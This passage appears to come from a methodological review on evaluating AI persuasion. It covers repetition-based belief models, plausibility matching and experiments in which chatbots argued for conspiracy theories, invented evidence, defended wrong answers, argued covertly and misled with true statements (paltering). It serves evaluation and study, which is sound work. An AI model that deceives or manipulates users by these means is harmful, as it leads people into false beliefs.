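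For a long time, many psychologists thought that repetition made statements more believable only when people were unsure about them. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, reported that it had no effect on entirely implausible statements such as "The Earth is a perfect square". A year later, Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed that repetition may affect all statements equally, but that the effect hardly shows in people's answers when almost everyone answers "false" anyway.

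### A model of the push

Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned the 2019 proposal into a pair of equations. When someone judges a statement, they form an impression of how true it seems. These impressions vary, and they follow a bell curve centred on the statement's plausibility. If an impression is above a fixed threshold, the person answers "true". Repetition moves the whole bell curve upwards. The probability of answering "true" is then

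$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{new}) = \Phi\left(\frac{p - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{repeated}) = \Phi\left(\frac{p + f - 0.5}{\sigma}\right)$$

where

- $p$ is the statement's plausibility on a hidden scale. It isn't a probability, and in the 2019 simulations it ran from −1 to 2.
- $f$ is the amount that repetition adds to $p$.
- 0.5 is the threshold for answering "true".
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the bell curve, which Aktepe and Heck fix at 0.5.
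- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so $\Phi(0)$ is 50%.

Suppose repetition gives every statement a push of 0.3 standard deviations, so $f = 0.15$. If 2% of people call a statement true when it is new, $(p - 0.5)/\sigma$ is about −2.05. The push raises this to −1.75, and $\Phi(-1.75)$ is about 4%, so about 4% of people call the statement true after repetition. The table gives the same calculation for two other statements.

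| "True" when new | Position before the push | Position after the push | "True" when repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.05 | −1.75 | 4% | 2 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 62% | 12 points |
| 90% | 1.28 | 1.58 | 94% | 4 points |

The push is the same in all three rows, but the gain for the middle statement is six times the gain for the least plausible one. A push changes someone's answer only if their impression was already just below the threshold. Many people's impressions are just below it when a statement divides people evenly. When a statement is absurd, almost everyone's impression is too far below the threshold for the push to lift it over.

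### Is the push really the same for every statement?

Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested their idea on about 500 people and 80 statements ranging from the absurd to the obvious. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 48% to 52% overall, and it had the largest effect on statements that about half the participants believed. This matches the table above, but a push that really was stronger for those statements could produce a similar pattern. Aktepe and Heck simulated the original statistical test and found that it would often fail to distinguish the two possibilities.

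They therefore fitted four versions of the model directly to people's answers, using the 2019 data and a second experiment by Nadarevic and colleagues. In each version, $m$ sets the overall size of the push. The last two columns give Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are under a constant push than under that row's version.

| How the push varies | $f$ | 2019 data | Nadarevic data |
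|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $m$ | – | – |
| Stronger for plausible statements | $mp$ | over 1,000 | over 100,000 |
| Stronger for implausible statements | $m(1-p)$ | over 10,000 | over 100 |
| Strongest in the middle | $2m(0.5 - \lvert p - 0.5 \rvert)$ | 56 | over 1,000 |

If all four versions start out equally likely, the constant-push version has a probability of 98.2% given the 2019 data and 99.6% given the Nadarevic data. The estimated push was about 0.14 standard deviations in the 2019 experiment and 0.32 in the Nadarevic experiment, so the 0.3 in the worked example is realistic for a single repetition.

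The evidence against a push that peaks in the middle is weaker than these figures suggest. A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a statement of which values of $m$ are likely before seeing the data. Aktepe and Heck gave each version its own prior, chosen so that all four predicted about the same average effect. When they gave all four the same prior, the 2019 data barely distinguished the constant push from the one that peaks in the middle, and under one choice of prior the data favoured the peak. The Nadarevic data still clearly favoured the constant push. This matters to evaluators because absurd claims really do resist a push that peaks in the middle, but not a constant one.

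Whether the effect of repetition is constant also depends on the curve that links impressions to answers. Many statisticians would use odds in place of the bell curve. Measured in odds, repetition in the worked example seems to work better on the least plausible statement, where it multiplies the odds of a "true" answer by about 2, than on the middle one, where it multiplies them by about 1.6. Aktepe and Heck acknowledge that no experiment can establish the exact shape of the curve.

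### Can repetition shift belief in absurd statements?

If repetition also shifts belief in absurd statements, a finer scale should detect the change. In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) showed each of 232 participants eight of the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, five times each. Participants then rated all 16 from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true).

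The average rating was −43.57 for new statements and −41.21 for repeated ones, a difference of 2.4 points or 0.28 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Repetition made the statements seem slightly less false, though people still firmly rejected them. The experiment used more repetitions and a finer scale than Pennycook and colleagues had, so we can't tell which of these made the effect detectable.

Participants also varied a lot around the average. About 53% rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones, 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them as less true. Some of the 28% may be due to chance, since each person rated only eight statements of each kind. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the familiarity of an absurd statement as a sign that it was false.

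### Conspiracy theories and trivia

Psychologists have also tested whether repetition increases belief in some kinds of claim less because of their content. Béna, Rihet and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition could increase the perceived truth of conspiracy theories*, had 299 French speakers judge 20 trivia statements and 20 well-known conspiracy claims, such as the claim that the Moon landing was faked. Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 65% to 79% for trivia, but only from 19% to 22% for conspiracy claims. The standardised effect was about four times as large for trivia (0.65 against 0.17).

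People found the conspiracy claims much less plausible to begin with, so the model would predict a smaller gain for them even if people weren't on their guard against conspiracy theories. But the bell curve doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Converting the averages back through it gives a push of about 0.42 standard deviations for trivia and 0.11 for conspiracy claims. With the same push as the trivia, belief in the conspiracy claims should have risen to about 32%, not 22%. This is a rough calculation, because it treats all 20 claims of each kind as one.

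Béna and colleagues suggest another reason. In a French survey, 63% of people had already heard the claim about the Moon landing. For them, the experiment was one more encounter after many, and later encounters have less effect than the second. Most participants had probably never seen the trivia before.

In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) repeated the comparison with claims matched for plausibility. They first had 96 people each rate 40 of 80 conspiracy claims from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). They then paired conspiracy claims with false trivia statements whose average ratings, collected earlier, were within 0.05 points of theirs. For example, they paired the claim that a conspiracy killed John F. Kennedy (3.02) with the claim that Gotti was the criminal known as "Scarface" (3.00). This gave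 36 pairs, which they tested on 296 new participants.

Repetition raised ratings by 0.08 points for conspiracy claims and 0.15 for trivia, or 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations. Most of the gap had gone. The effect on conspiracy claims was almost the same as in the French study, while the effect on trivia was less than half as large, now that the trivia was just as hard to believe. (The two experiments also used different countries and response scales, so matching may not account for all of the change.)

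It is unclear whether any gap remains. In Bowes and Fazio's preregistered analysis, the difference between conspiracy claims and trivia narrowly missed significance (p = 0.061). A further analysis of ratings of individual statements found a small but significant difference (0.08 points, p = 0.044). A Bayesian analysis found the data 1.7 times more likely without a difference than with one, which is weak evidence against a difference. The experiment had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed. It supports the view that plausibility explains most of the gap, but not that the effect is identical for both kinds of claim.

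If two claims start from the same level of belief, belief in each has the same room to rise, so evaluators can compare the effects directly. Converting the results afterwards would require knowing the right curve.

The studies in the meta-analysis don't show how much plausibility matters overall. Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), and suggest that researchers often hadn't chosen the headlines to be ambiguous. But they didn't analyse baseline plausibility, so the difference could come from the headline format, plausibility or both.

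### From repetition to AI arguments

Applying the model to a persuasion evaluation involves two assumptions that evaluators should test.

The model predicts how many people answer "true", while most persuasion trials ask for a rating from 0 to 100. If everybody rates a claim at 35, the average belief is 35, but perhaps nobody would call the claim true. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking for both a rating and a true-or-false answer, and using only the true-or-false answers in the model.

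It is also an assumption that an AI's arguments push every claim equally hard. A chatbot arguing that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis can talk about joints and wear, and perhaps misread a real study. It has much less to work with when arguing that the Moon is made of cheese. In that case the push would be stronger for plausible claims, which is one of the versions that Aktepe and Heck rejected for repetition. The push could also be stronger for implausible claims, since people may have no counterarguments ready for a claim they have never heard anyone defend. A team that tests claims in several plausibility bands can calculate the push in each and check whether it is about the same.

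### Pretesting the claims

The team should first pretest more claims than the sample-size calculation requires, because many won't have a match. Bowes and Fazio began with 80 conspiracy claims and kept 36. Raters should rate each claim's plausibility from 0 to 100, then say whether they think it is true or false and whether they have heard it before. The last question lets the team match claims on familiarity as well as plausibility.

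Another reason to keep these raters out of the main trial is that judging a statement's truth may weaken the effect of repeating it. Ye and colleagues found an illusory truth effect of only 0.10 when participants had judged the statements' truth at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task.

This result also raises the possibility that giving a baseline rating makes people in a persuasion trial more resistant. The trial would then understate how much the chatbot can persuade people who haven't been asked to stop and think. The research on repetition doesn't show whether this happens with arguments. A team could find out by asking a random half of participants for a baseline rating and comparing the two halves at the end. Participants without a baseline rating can still contribute to the main result, because random assignment makes the control group a fair comparison.

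Pretesting also helps reduce noise. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) reanalysed 32 studies and found that answers were more erratic when researchers mixed statements people knew with statements they didn't. In the data from the 2018 experiment with the square Earth, the unexplained variation from one answer to the next, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.68 with all the statements but 0.50 with only the unfamiliar trivia. The paper studied differences between people, and its comparisons across studies are descriptive, but the result gives evaluators a reason to analyse claims of similar plausibility together.

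### Matching and banding

If the team wants to compare two kinds of claim, such as health claims and historical ones, it should match each claim of one kind with a claim of the other. If it only wants to know how a chatbot's efficacy varies with a claim's plausibility, the bands described earlier are enough.

A single pair may be a poor match even when its two average ratings are close. A difference of 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 6 is equivalent to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, but with about 48 ratings per claim, each average could easily be off by 8 points. Over 36 pairs these errors mostly cancel, and in Bowes and Fazio's main experiment the new conspiracy claims averaged 2.83 and the new trivia 2.80. Both averages were about 0.2 higher than in the pretests, so the match is worth checking again in the main trial.

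Two claims can have the same average belief rating but leave a chatbot different amounts of room to persuade people. Suppose everybody rates one claim at about 35, while a third of people rate another at 95 and the rest rate it at 5, which also averages 35. Most people firmly reject the second claim, and the others already believe it. Conspiracy theories may tend towards this pattern, since Bowes and Fazio found that belief in them depended more strongly on a person's general inclination to believe conspiracy theories than belief in trivia did. Evaluators should therefore compare the spread of ratings as well as the average.

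The claims used for the main comparison should also stay away from the ends of the scale, where a few answers can change the result. In a control group of 200 people, if four call an absurd claim true, the share is 2%, and if six do, it is 3%. That difference is 0.17 standard deviations on the bell curve, more than the entire effect of repetition in the 2019 experiment. For a claim near 50%, two people out of 200 make a difference of about 0.03. A team may still want a low band to test whether its chatbot can persuade people of an absurd claim at all, but it shouldn't use that band to rank chatbots.

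### Reporting raw and transformed effects

Even well-chosen bands differ in their starting points, so the report should give each effect in percentage points and also as a push on the bell curve. If $q_E$ is the share of the exposed group that answers "true" after the conversation, and $q_C$ is the share of the control group, then

$$\text{push} = \Phi^{-1}(q_E) - \Phi^{-1}(q_C)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the earlier calculation and turns a percentage back into a position on the bell curve. Suppose a chatbot argues for claims in two bands, with these results:

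| Band | Control group | Exposed group | Raw effect | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 9% | 5 points | 0.41 |
| Moderate | 35% | 50% | 15 points | 0.39 |

The chatbot's raw effect in percentage points was three times as large in the moderate band, but its push on the bell curve was about the same in both bands. The raw effect is the better guide to harm because it measures how many people ended up believing something false. The push is more useful for comparing chatbots tested on claims of different plausibility. For example, if another team reports a raw effect of 5 points from claims that start at 35%, its chatbot's push is only about 0.13, so that chatbot is probably much less persuasive than the one in the table.

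Both figures need confidence intervals, and the interval for the push will be wide for claims near 0% or 100%. If nobody in the control group answers "true", the formula has no finite value, and the team should report only the raw effect for that claim. The bell curve is an assumption, so the team should also publish the share of "true" answers in each group for every claim so that readers can redo the calculation with odds or another curve.

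## Choosing between a single message and a conversation

A chatbot, unlike a headline, can answer a reader's objections and offer more evidence. If doing so worked as well for absurd claims as for moderate ones, evaluators could worry much less about how plausible their test claims are, and a team that tested a model only with single messages would badly underestimate how persuasive it is.

### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

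Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and wrote down why they partly believed it and partly doubted it. An AI model condensed this into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, then asked them to rate the sentence again. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and the median conversation in the first three experiments lasted between five and six minutes.

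In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against, and the two shifts did not differ significantly in size (p = 0.23). Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 new participants and found similar shifts, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. The ordinary model was just as compliant, and tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

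Belief in Study 1 rose by 13.6 points, or 1.19 standard deviations. The second figure is large because the researchers excluded everyone who started below 25 or above 75, which left starting beliefs with a standard deviation of only about 11 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the same rise would be 0.45 standard deviations. Evaluators who compare trials with different entry rules should therefore compare changes in points.

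None of the four experiments had a control group, because earlier trials of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked with an AI about something else. Random assignment still makes the total gap of 25.7 points in Study 1 trustworthy, but how much of it came from each direction is less certain. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), which reports a different trial that did have a control group, found that belief fell by 1.4 points without any argument. If the same drift had happened in Study 1, the chatbot would have added 15.0 points when arguing for the theory and removed only 10.7 when arguing against it, a significant difference. However, the control group began at about 81, so it had more room to fall. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can persuade in both directions, but weaker evidence that it does so equally well.

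Very large shifts were more common away from conspiracy theories than toward them. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Part of this gap may reflect how much room people had to move on the scale. Participants had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by 40. If starting beliefs roughly followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of participants could have risen that far and about nine-tenths could have fallen that far. Among people with enough room, the shares would then be about 18% for the case against and 10% for the case in favour, so room would explain only some of the gap.

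Participants liked the chatbot better when it misled them. In Study 1, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory (4.11 against 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the chatbot was supporting a theory they already half believed. In the July 2026 version of the paper, one sentence about the pooled results of all four studies reverses these ratings. That sentence probably names the wrong group, since the abstract, the results of Studies 1 and 2, and the discussion all report better ratings for the misleading chatbot.

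Before anyone left, the researchers corrected what the misleading chatbot had said. Participants read that the chatbot might have used false or invented information, then talked with a second AI that had the transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level, and Study 2 showed a similar reversal. These ratings came straight after the correction, so they don't measure how long its effect lasts.

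### The theories were plausible to the participants

An automated check rated 91% of these theories as false and 2% as true, but each participant had picked a theory that they thought might well be true. Their average starting belief was 55, which lies between the moderate and high bands described earlier. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot can persuade people of claims they find absurd, because nobody who found their claim absurd took part.

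The results also can't be applied directly to the public. Suppose a fifth of adults are unsure about a particular theory, and a conversation raises their belief by 13.6 points but has no effect on everyone else. The average shift among all adults would be 2.7 points. A team that chose the theory itself and recruited people at random would get a result closer to 2.7 points.

The model of repetition from the previous section gives a rough estimate for an absurd claim. If the average ratings stand in for shares of "true" answers, going from 55% to 69% is a shift of about 0.36 standard deviations. If only 2% of people accepted a claim, the same shift would raise the share to about 4.5%. This assumes the chatbot could argue as well for the absurd claim, which is doubtful. Even among people who were initially unsure, Costello and colleagues found that the estimated gap between arguing for and arguing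 against a theory was 38.7 points for theories about 9/11 as an "inside job", but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51. The two theories may attract different people, or there may be more to say about one than the other.

### Do falsehoods make a chatbot more persuasive?

A chatbot that can lie has more claims to choose from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Each model received one of eight instructions about how to persuade, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

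Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The experiments can't show whether the inaccurate claims persuaded people, because the changes that lowered accuracy also raised the number of claims, and the researchers didn't vary one while holding the other fixed. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If a model has to produce 25 claims about a local bus subsidy, it may run out of well-supported ones after 10, and the rest may be guesses. The number of claims might persuade the reader, and the errors might only be a by-product of making so many.

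Study 3 of the conspiracy experiments comes closer to separating the two. The ordinary GPT-4o talked with 818 people, but this time it was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The number of checkable claims per conversation barely changed (12.0, against 12.6 in Study 2). But when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and belief rose by only 4.6 points instead of 11.9. When it argued against the theory, belief still fell by 11.0 points.

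Part of the drop arose because the chatbot didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the chatbot kept 64% of its effect from Study 2, or about 7.6 points. So of the 7.3 points lost overall, roughly 4 came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue for the theory. On these figures, the weaker arguments mattered at least as much as the chatbot switching sides, although the paper's discussion attributes the drop largely to the switching.

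This is some evidence that falsehoods help a persuader. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people between Studies 2 and 3, and the participants in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The age gap probably doesn't explain the result, since arguing against the theories worked about as well in both studies. A more serious possibility is that telling a model to be accurate also makes its arguments sound less confident.

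Falsehoods were also not necessary. About a quarter of the chatbot's claims for conspiracy theories in Studies 1 and 2 were false. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 points in Study 2. A chatbot can select suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is called paltering when done deliberately.

### Four models with the same instructions

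In Study 4, 1,272 people each talked with one of four more advanced models, which had their normal safeguards. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models had to argue for the participant's conspiracy theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
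| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Its figure of −14.0 fairly describes what a propagandist would have got from the model with this prompt, but not how persuasive GPT-5.2 would be if it cooperated. Evaluators should therefore report how often a model tried to persuade as well as the average effect on everyone assigned to it. If they report only conversations where the model complied, they should say so, because a model may argue more readily for the claims that are easiest to defend.

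Among the three models that usually complied, Claude Opus 4.6 shifted belief the most while making by far the fewest false claims. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but here the number of false claims would have been a poor guide to how much each model shifted belief. The newer models shifted belief more than GPT-4o did, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation (2,580 words against 1,250), so the extra persuasion may have come partly from length.

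Rankings of models may not carry over from one kind of claim to another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models on political issues in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. However, Grok 4 was not clearly behind Claude Opus 4.6 at promoting conspiracy theories.

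Participants in Study 4 also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Among those who heard the case against their theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok raised the proportion who would post in its favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, neither quite significant, and Gemini had no clear effect. These chatbots would have seemed much less worrying if the study had measured only sharing than if it had measured only belief.

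### How much does the conversation itself add?

*Just the Facts* examines why talking with an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories. The 2,193 participants in its two experiments already believed the theories, with an average starting belief of about 81. In the first experiment, a standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation to others as a debate, instructed the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. None of these changes clearly weakened the effect, but belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning.

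These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the full effect. Tone and length may still matter somewhat, even though the experiment found no sign of it.

The second experiment tested the conversation format. One group had the standard conversation, and another read a single message that the AI had written in reply to their reasons for believing. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 in a control group that talked about something else. Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% credible interval from 58% to 101%.

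Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The message therefore had about 71% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and about 66% with GPT-4.5, well within the range from *Just the Facts*. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of their advantage probably came from extra information rather than from the exchange itself.

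How a single message compares with a conversation depends heavily on what the message contains. In an experiment described below, a message that stated a wrong answer with no argument persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

Conversations also lose more participants. In *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting the conversation, compared with 0.8% after being assigned to the single message. If the chatbot annoyed the people who left, the average effect among those who stayed will be too high. When the researchers counted everyone who left as unmoved, the effects relative to the control group were 12.5 points for the conversation and 10.3 for the message, so the drop-outs made little difference.

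Only the comparison with the bare statement involved persuading people of something false, and that statement included no argument. It is therefore still unclear how much a conversation adds to a well-argued message for a false claim. A false claim might gain more from conversation than a true one, because the AI can respond when a doubtful reader raises an objection that a fixed message doesn't anticipate. It might also gain less, because a conversation gives the reader more chances to notice that the claim is false.

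### Advisers that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested false claims directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

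In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right before, and 61% of the time if the adviser had always been wrong. In the second experiment, they got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference (90% versus 89%). They were unsure of their answers to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade.

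The third experiment was a harder test, because the fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong still talked 48% of people out of the right answer, which was not significantly different from the 38% for an adviser that had always been right.

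This result can still fit with the idea that people resist claims they find implausible, because a wrong answer to a physics puzzle is seldom absurd. The researchers chose questions that many people get wrong, and anyone who has seen a few such puzzles knows that the obvious answer can be wrong. Someone can be 95% sure of an answer and still find it natural that they missed something, which is much harder when the claim is that the Moon is made of cheese. Evaluators who want to test claims with a low baseline belief should include some that people reject because they know the facts and some that people reject on a hunch, and report the two separately.

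Jones and colleagues also tested for a truth advantage, meaning that an AI persuades more people when it argues for the truth. Across the first and last conversations of the four experiments, AI advisers persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with them when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. These figures exclude the third experiment's last conversations because the adviser always argued for a falsehood in them. The estimated advantage grew with people's confidence in their own answer, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Nearly all of it came from people who had been right to begin with, since they were much harder to persuade the more confident they were.

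This was an exploratory analysis, but it fits the conspiracy experiments well. The participants in those experiments were all unsure, and truth should make the least difference for unsure people. The finding that a chatbot could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them may not hold for people who have good reasons to reject the theories.

The transcripts also show that an AI argues better for some falsehoods than for others. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, and an AI that had to argue for day 5 admitted it was wrong in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, AI advisers conceded in 8% of conversations when arguing for a wrong answer, but in only 1 of 1,467 when arguing for a right one. So evaluators can't assume that a chatbot promotes every claim equally, the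 way repetition seems to. They should count concessions for each claim, because a small effect may mean that the AI ran out of arguments, not that people resisted them.

When each participant is given several claims, it is better to correct everything at the end of the session. Telling people the truth after each conversation makes them trust the chatbot less in the next one, so the later results will understate how well it persuades people who don't get feedback.

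### Friendly chatbots and wrong health advice

A conversational style may make a chatbot's far-fetched claims more credible, even in a short exchange. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. Each participant sent one health question from a list, and the chatbot gave a wrong answer in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. One of the wrong answers, which Liao called ridiculous, was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

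The researchers measured how credible people found two styles of the same misinformation, not whether their beliefs changed, so this doesn't show that the chatbot convinced anyone about ginger. If the plain version averaged 2 out of 7 for credibility and the chatty one 3, people would still reject the claim on average. The main lesson for evaluators is to keep the style constant. If a chatbot is warm when it argues for moderate claims and formal when it argues for absurd ones, the team will mistake an effect of style for an effect of plausibility.

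Some versions of the chatbot let people check whether evidence supported the answer. A small warning icon made no difference, but people who clicked a button to verify the answer trusted the chatbot less. In the version where clicking was optional, the people who clicked may already have been more doubtful. Evaluators should still decide whether participants can look things up, and report their choice, since an ordinary user with a browser can check a claim in a few seconds.

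### Arguments that nobody asked for

In most of these trials, the chatbot starts arguing with the participant at once. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use, with 3,160 people randomly assigned to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

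Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, the gap is smaller but still about tenfold (0.034 against 0.36). The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbot users don't have to sit through an argument.

The experiment tested opinions about a policy, not false claims, so it doesn't show whether the effect on belief in a false claim would be larger or smaller. A user who asks for help with a sore hand might accept a passing remark that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis without examining it, whereas people tend to notice when somebody disagrees with their politics. The average of 1 point also depends on both how often the topic came up and how well the chatbot argued when it did. A team running a covert trial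 should record both. If the topic came up for one participant in ten and belief in a false claim rose by 10 points in those people, the average over everyone would also be 1 point, even though the chatbot had harmed the users who raised the topic.

There is a similar gap between trials and the outside world for AI persuasion in general. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli (2026) cites this study in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and argues that there is still no sign of persuasion on that scale outside such studies. An open conversation in a trial shows how persuasive a model can be once it has someone's attention, but not whether it can get that attention.

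### Picking a format

A **single message** is the natural choice when the threat is a post, an advert or an AI-written article, because people would see it in that form. It also gives the team much more control. Everyone reads the same text, fact-checkers and an ethics board can review it beforehand, and the team can match messages for length and number of claims across the plausibility bands. A trial is also easier to repeat, because a saved message stays available after a model is retired. Jones and colleagues had to change models for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

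The message should contain an argument, because a bare assertion will make almost any model look unpersuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people single AI responses and found that detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. In a surprising number of trials, people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread which side it was on. Asking participants what the message argued will identify these misreadings. The team should report results for everyone and separately for those who understood the message.

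A **conversation** is the better test of deliberate misuse through a chatbot, and the only sensible test of unprompted manipulation, where the model has to choose its own tactics as the exchange develops. It also suits a team that wants to know how far a model can push a claim when people object. But every participant gets a different stimulus, so the team has to read or automatically code the transcripts to see whether the model tried to persuade, whether it gave up and how much of what it said was false. The team also has to correct claims it had not seen before the trial, which is why Costello and colleagues gave the correcting AI each participant's full transcript.

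For a model's ordinary errors, the format should match how people encountered them. A wrong date in a search summary should be tested with a single message. If users tend to question an answer, participants should be able to do so in the trial, since the model may correct itself or defend the mistake.

A team that can run both formats should randomly assign participants to a conversation, a message or a control group, using the same claims throughout. If the message comes from the same model and contains about as many checkable claims as the average conversation, the difference between the two groups is a reasonable estimate of what the exchange adds. A further group could read a transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would give them the same information and style but no answers to their own objections. Suppose belief rises by 8 points after the message, 9 after the transcript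 and 14 after a live conversation. Taking part would then account for 5 of the 6 extra points, and the team would have good reason to use conversations for any claim that people are likely to dispute.

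## Deciding whether to test false statements or misleading true ones

Here is a short message about bananas. Bananas are rich in potassium, and a tiny part of all potassium is radioactive. A lorryload of bananas can set off the radiation alarms at a port. Some people eat two or three bananas a day.

Every sentence is accurate, but a reader may well conclude that eating bananas exposes people to a dangerous amount of radiation, which is false. One banana gives a dose of about 0.1 microsieverts, roughly a hundredth of what people receive from their surroundings in a day.

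A fact-checker would find nothing false in this message's individual claims. An evaluation that counts only false statements can therefore miss a model that misleads people with true ones. Restricting a model to accurate claims doesn't fully solve the problem, since the chatbot restricted this way in the conspiracy experiments still raised belief a little.

### Misleading people without lying

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) examines paltering, the deliberate use of true statements to mislead. For example, if a car has failed to start twice in the past year and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, a seller who says "never" is lying, while one who replies that it started last week in freezing weather is paltering. Rogers and colleagues also distinguish paltering from lying by omission, where the seller stays silent while the buyer assumes the car is fine.

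In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land worth far more for commercial use than for housing. They negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and planned to use the land commercially. When the students asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied that the land was for housing, or paltered, misleading them with the true statement "We have only ever developed residential property before."

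| Buyer's answer | Sellers who identified the commercial plan | Lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Misleading true statement | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

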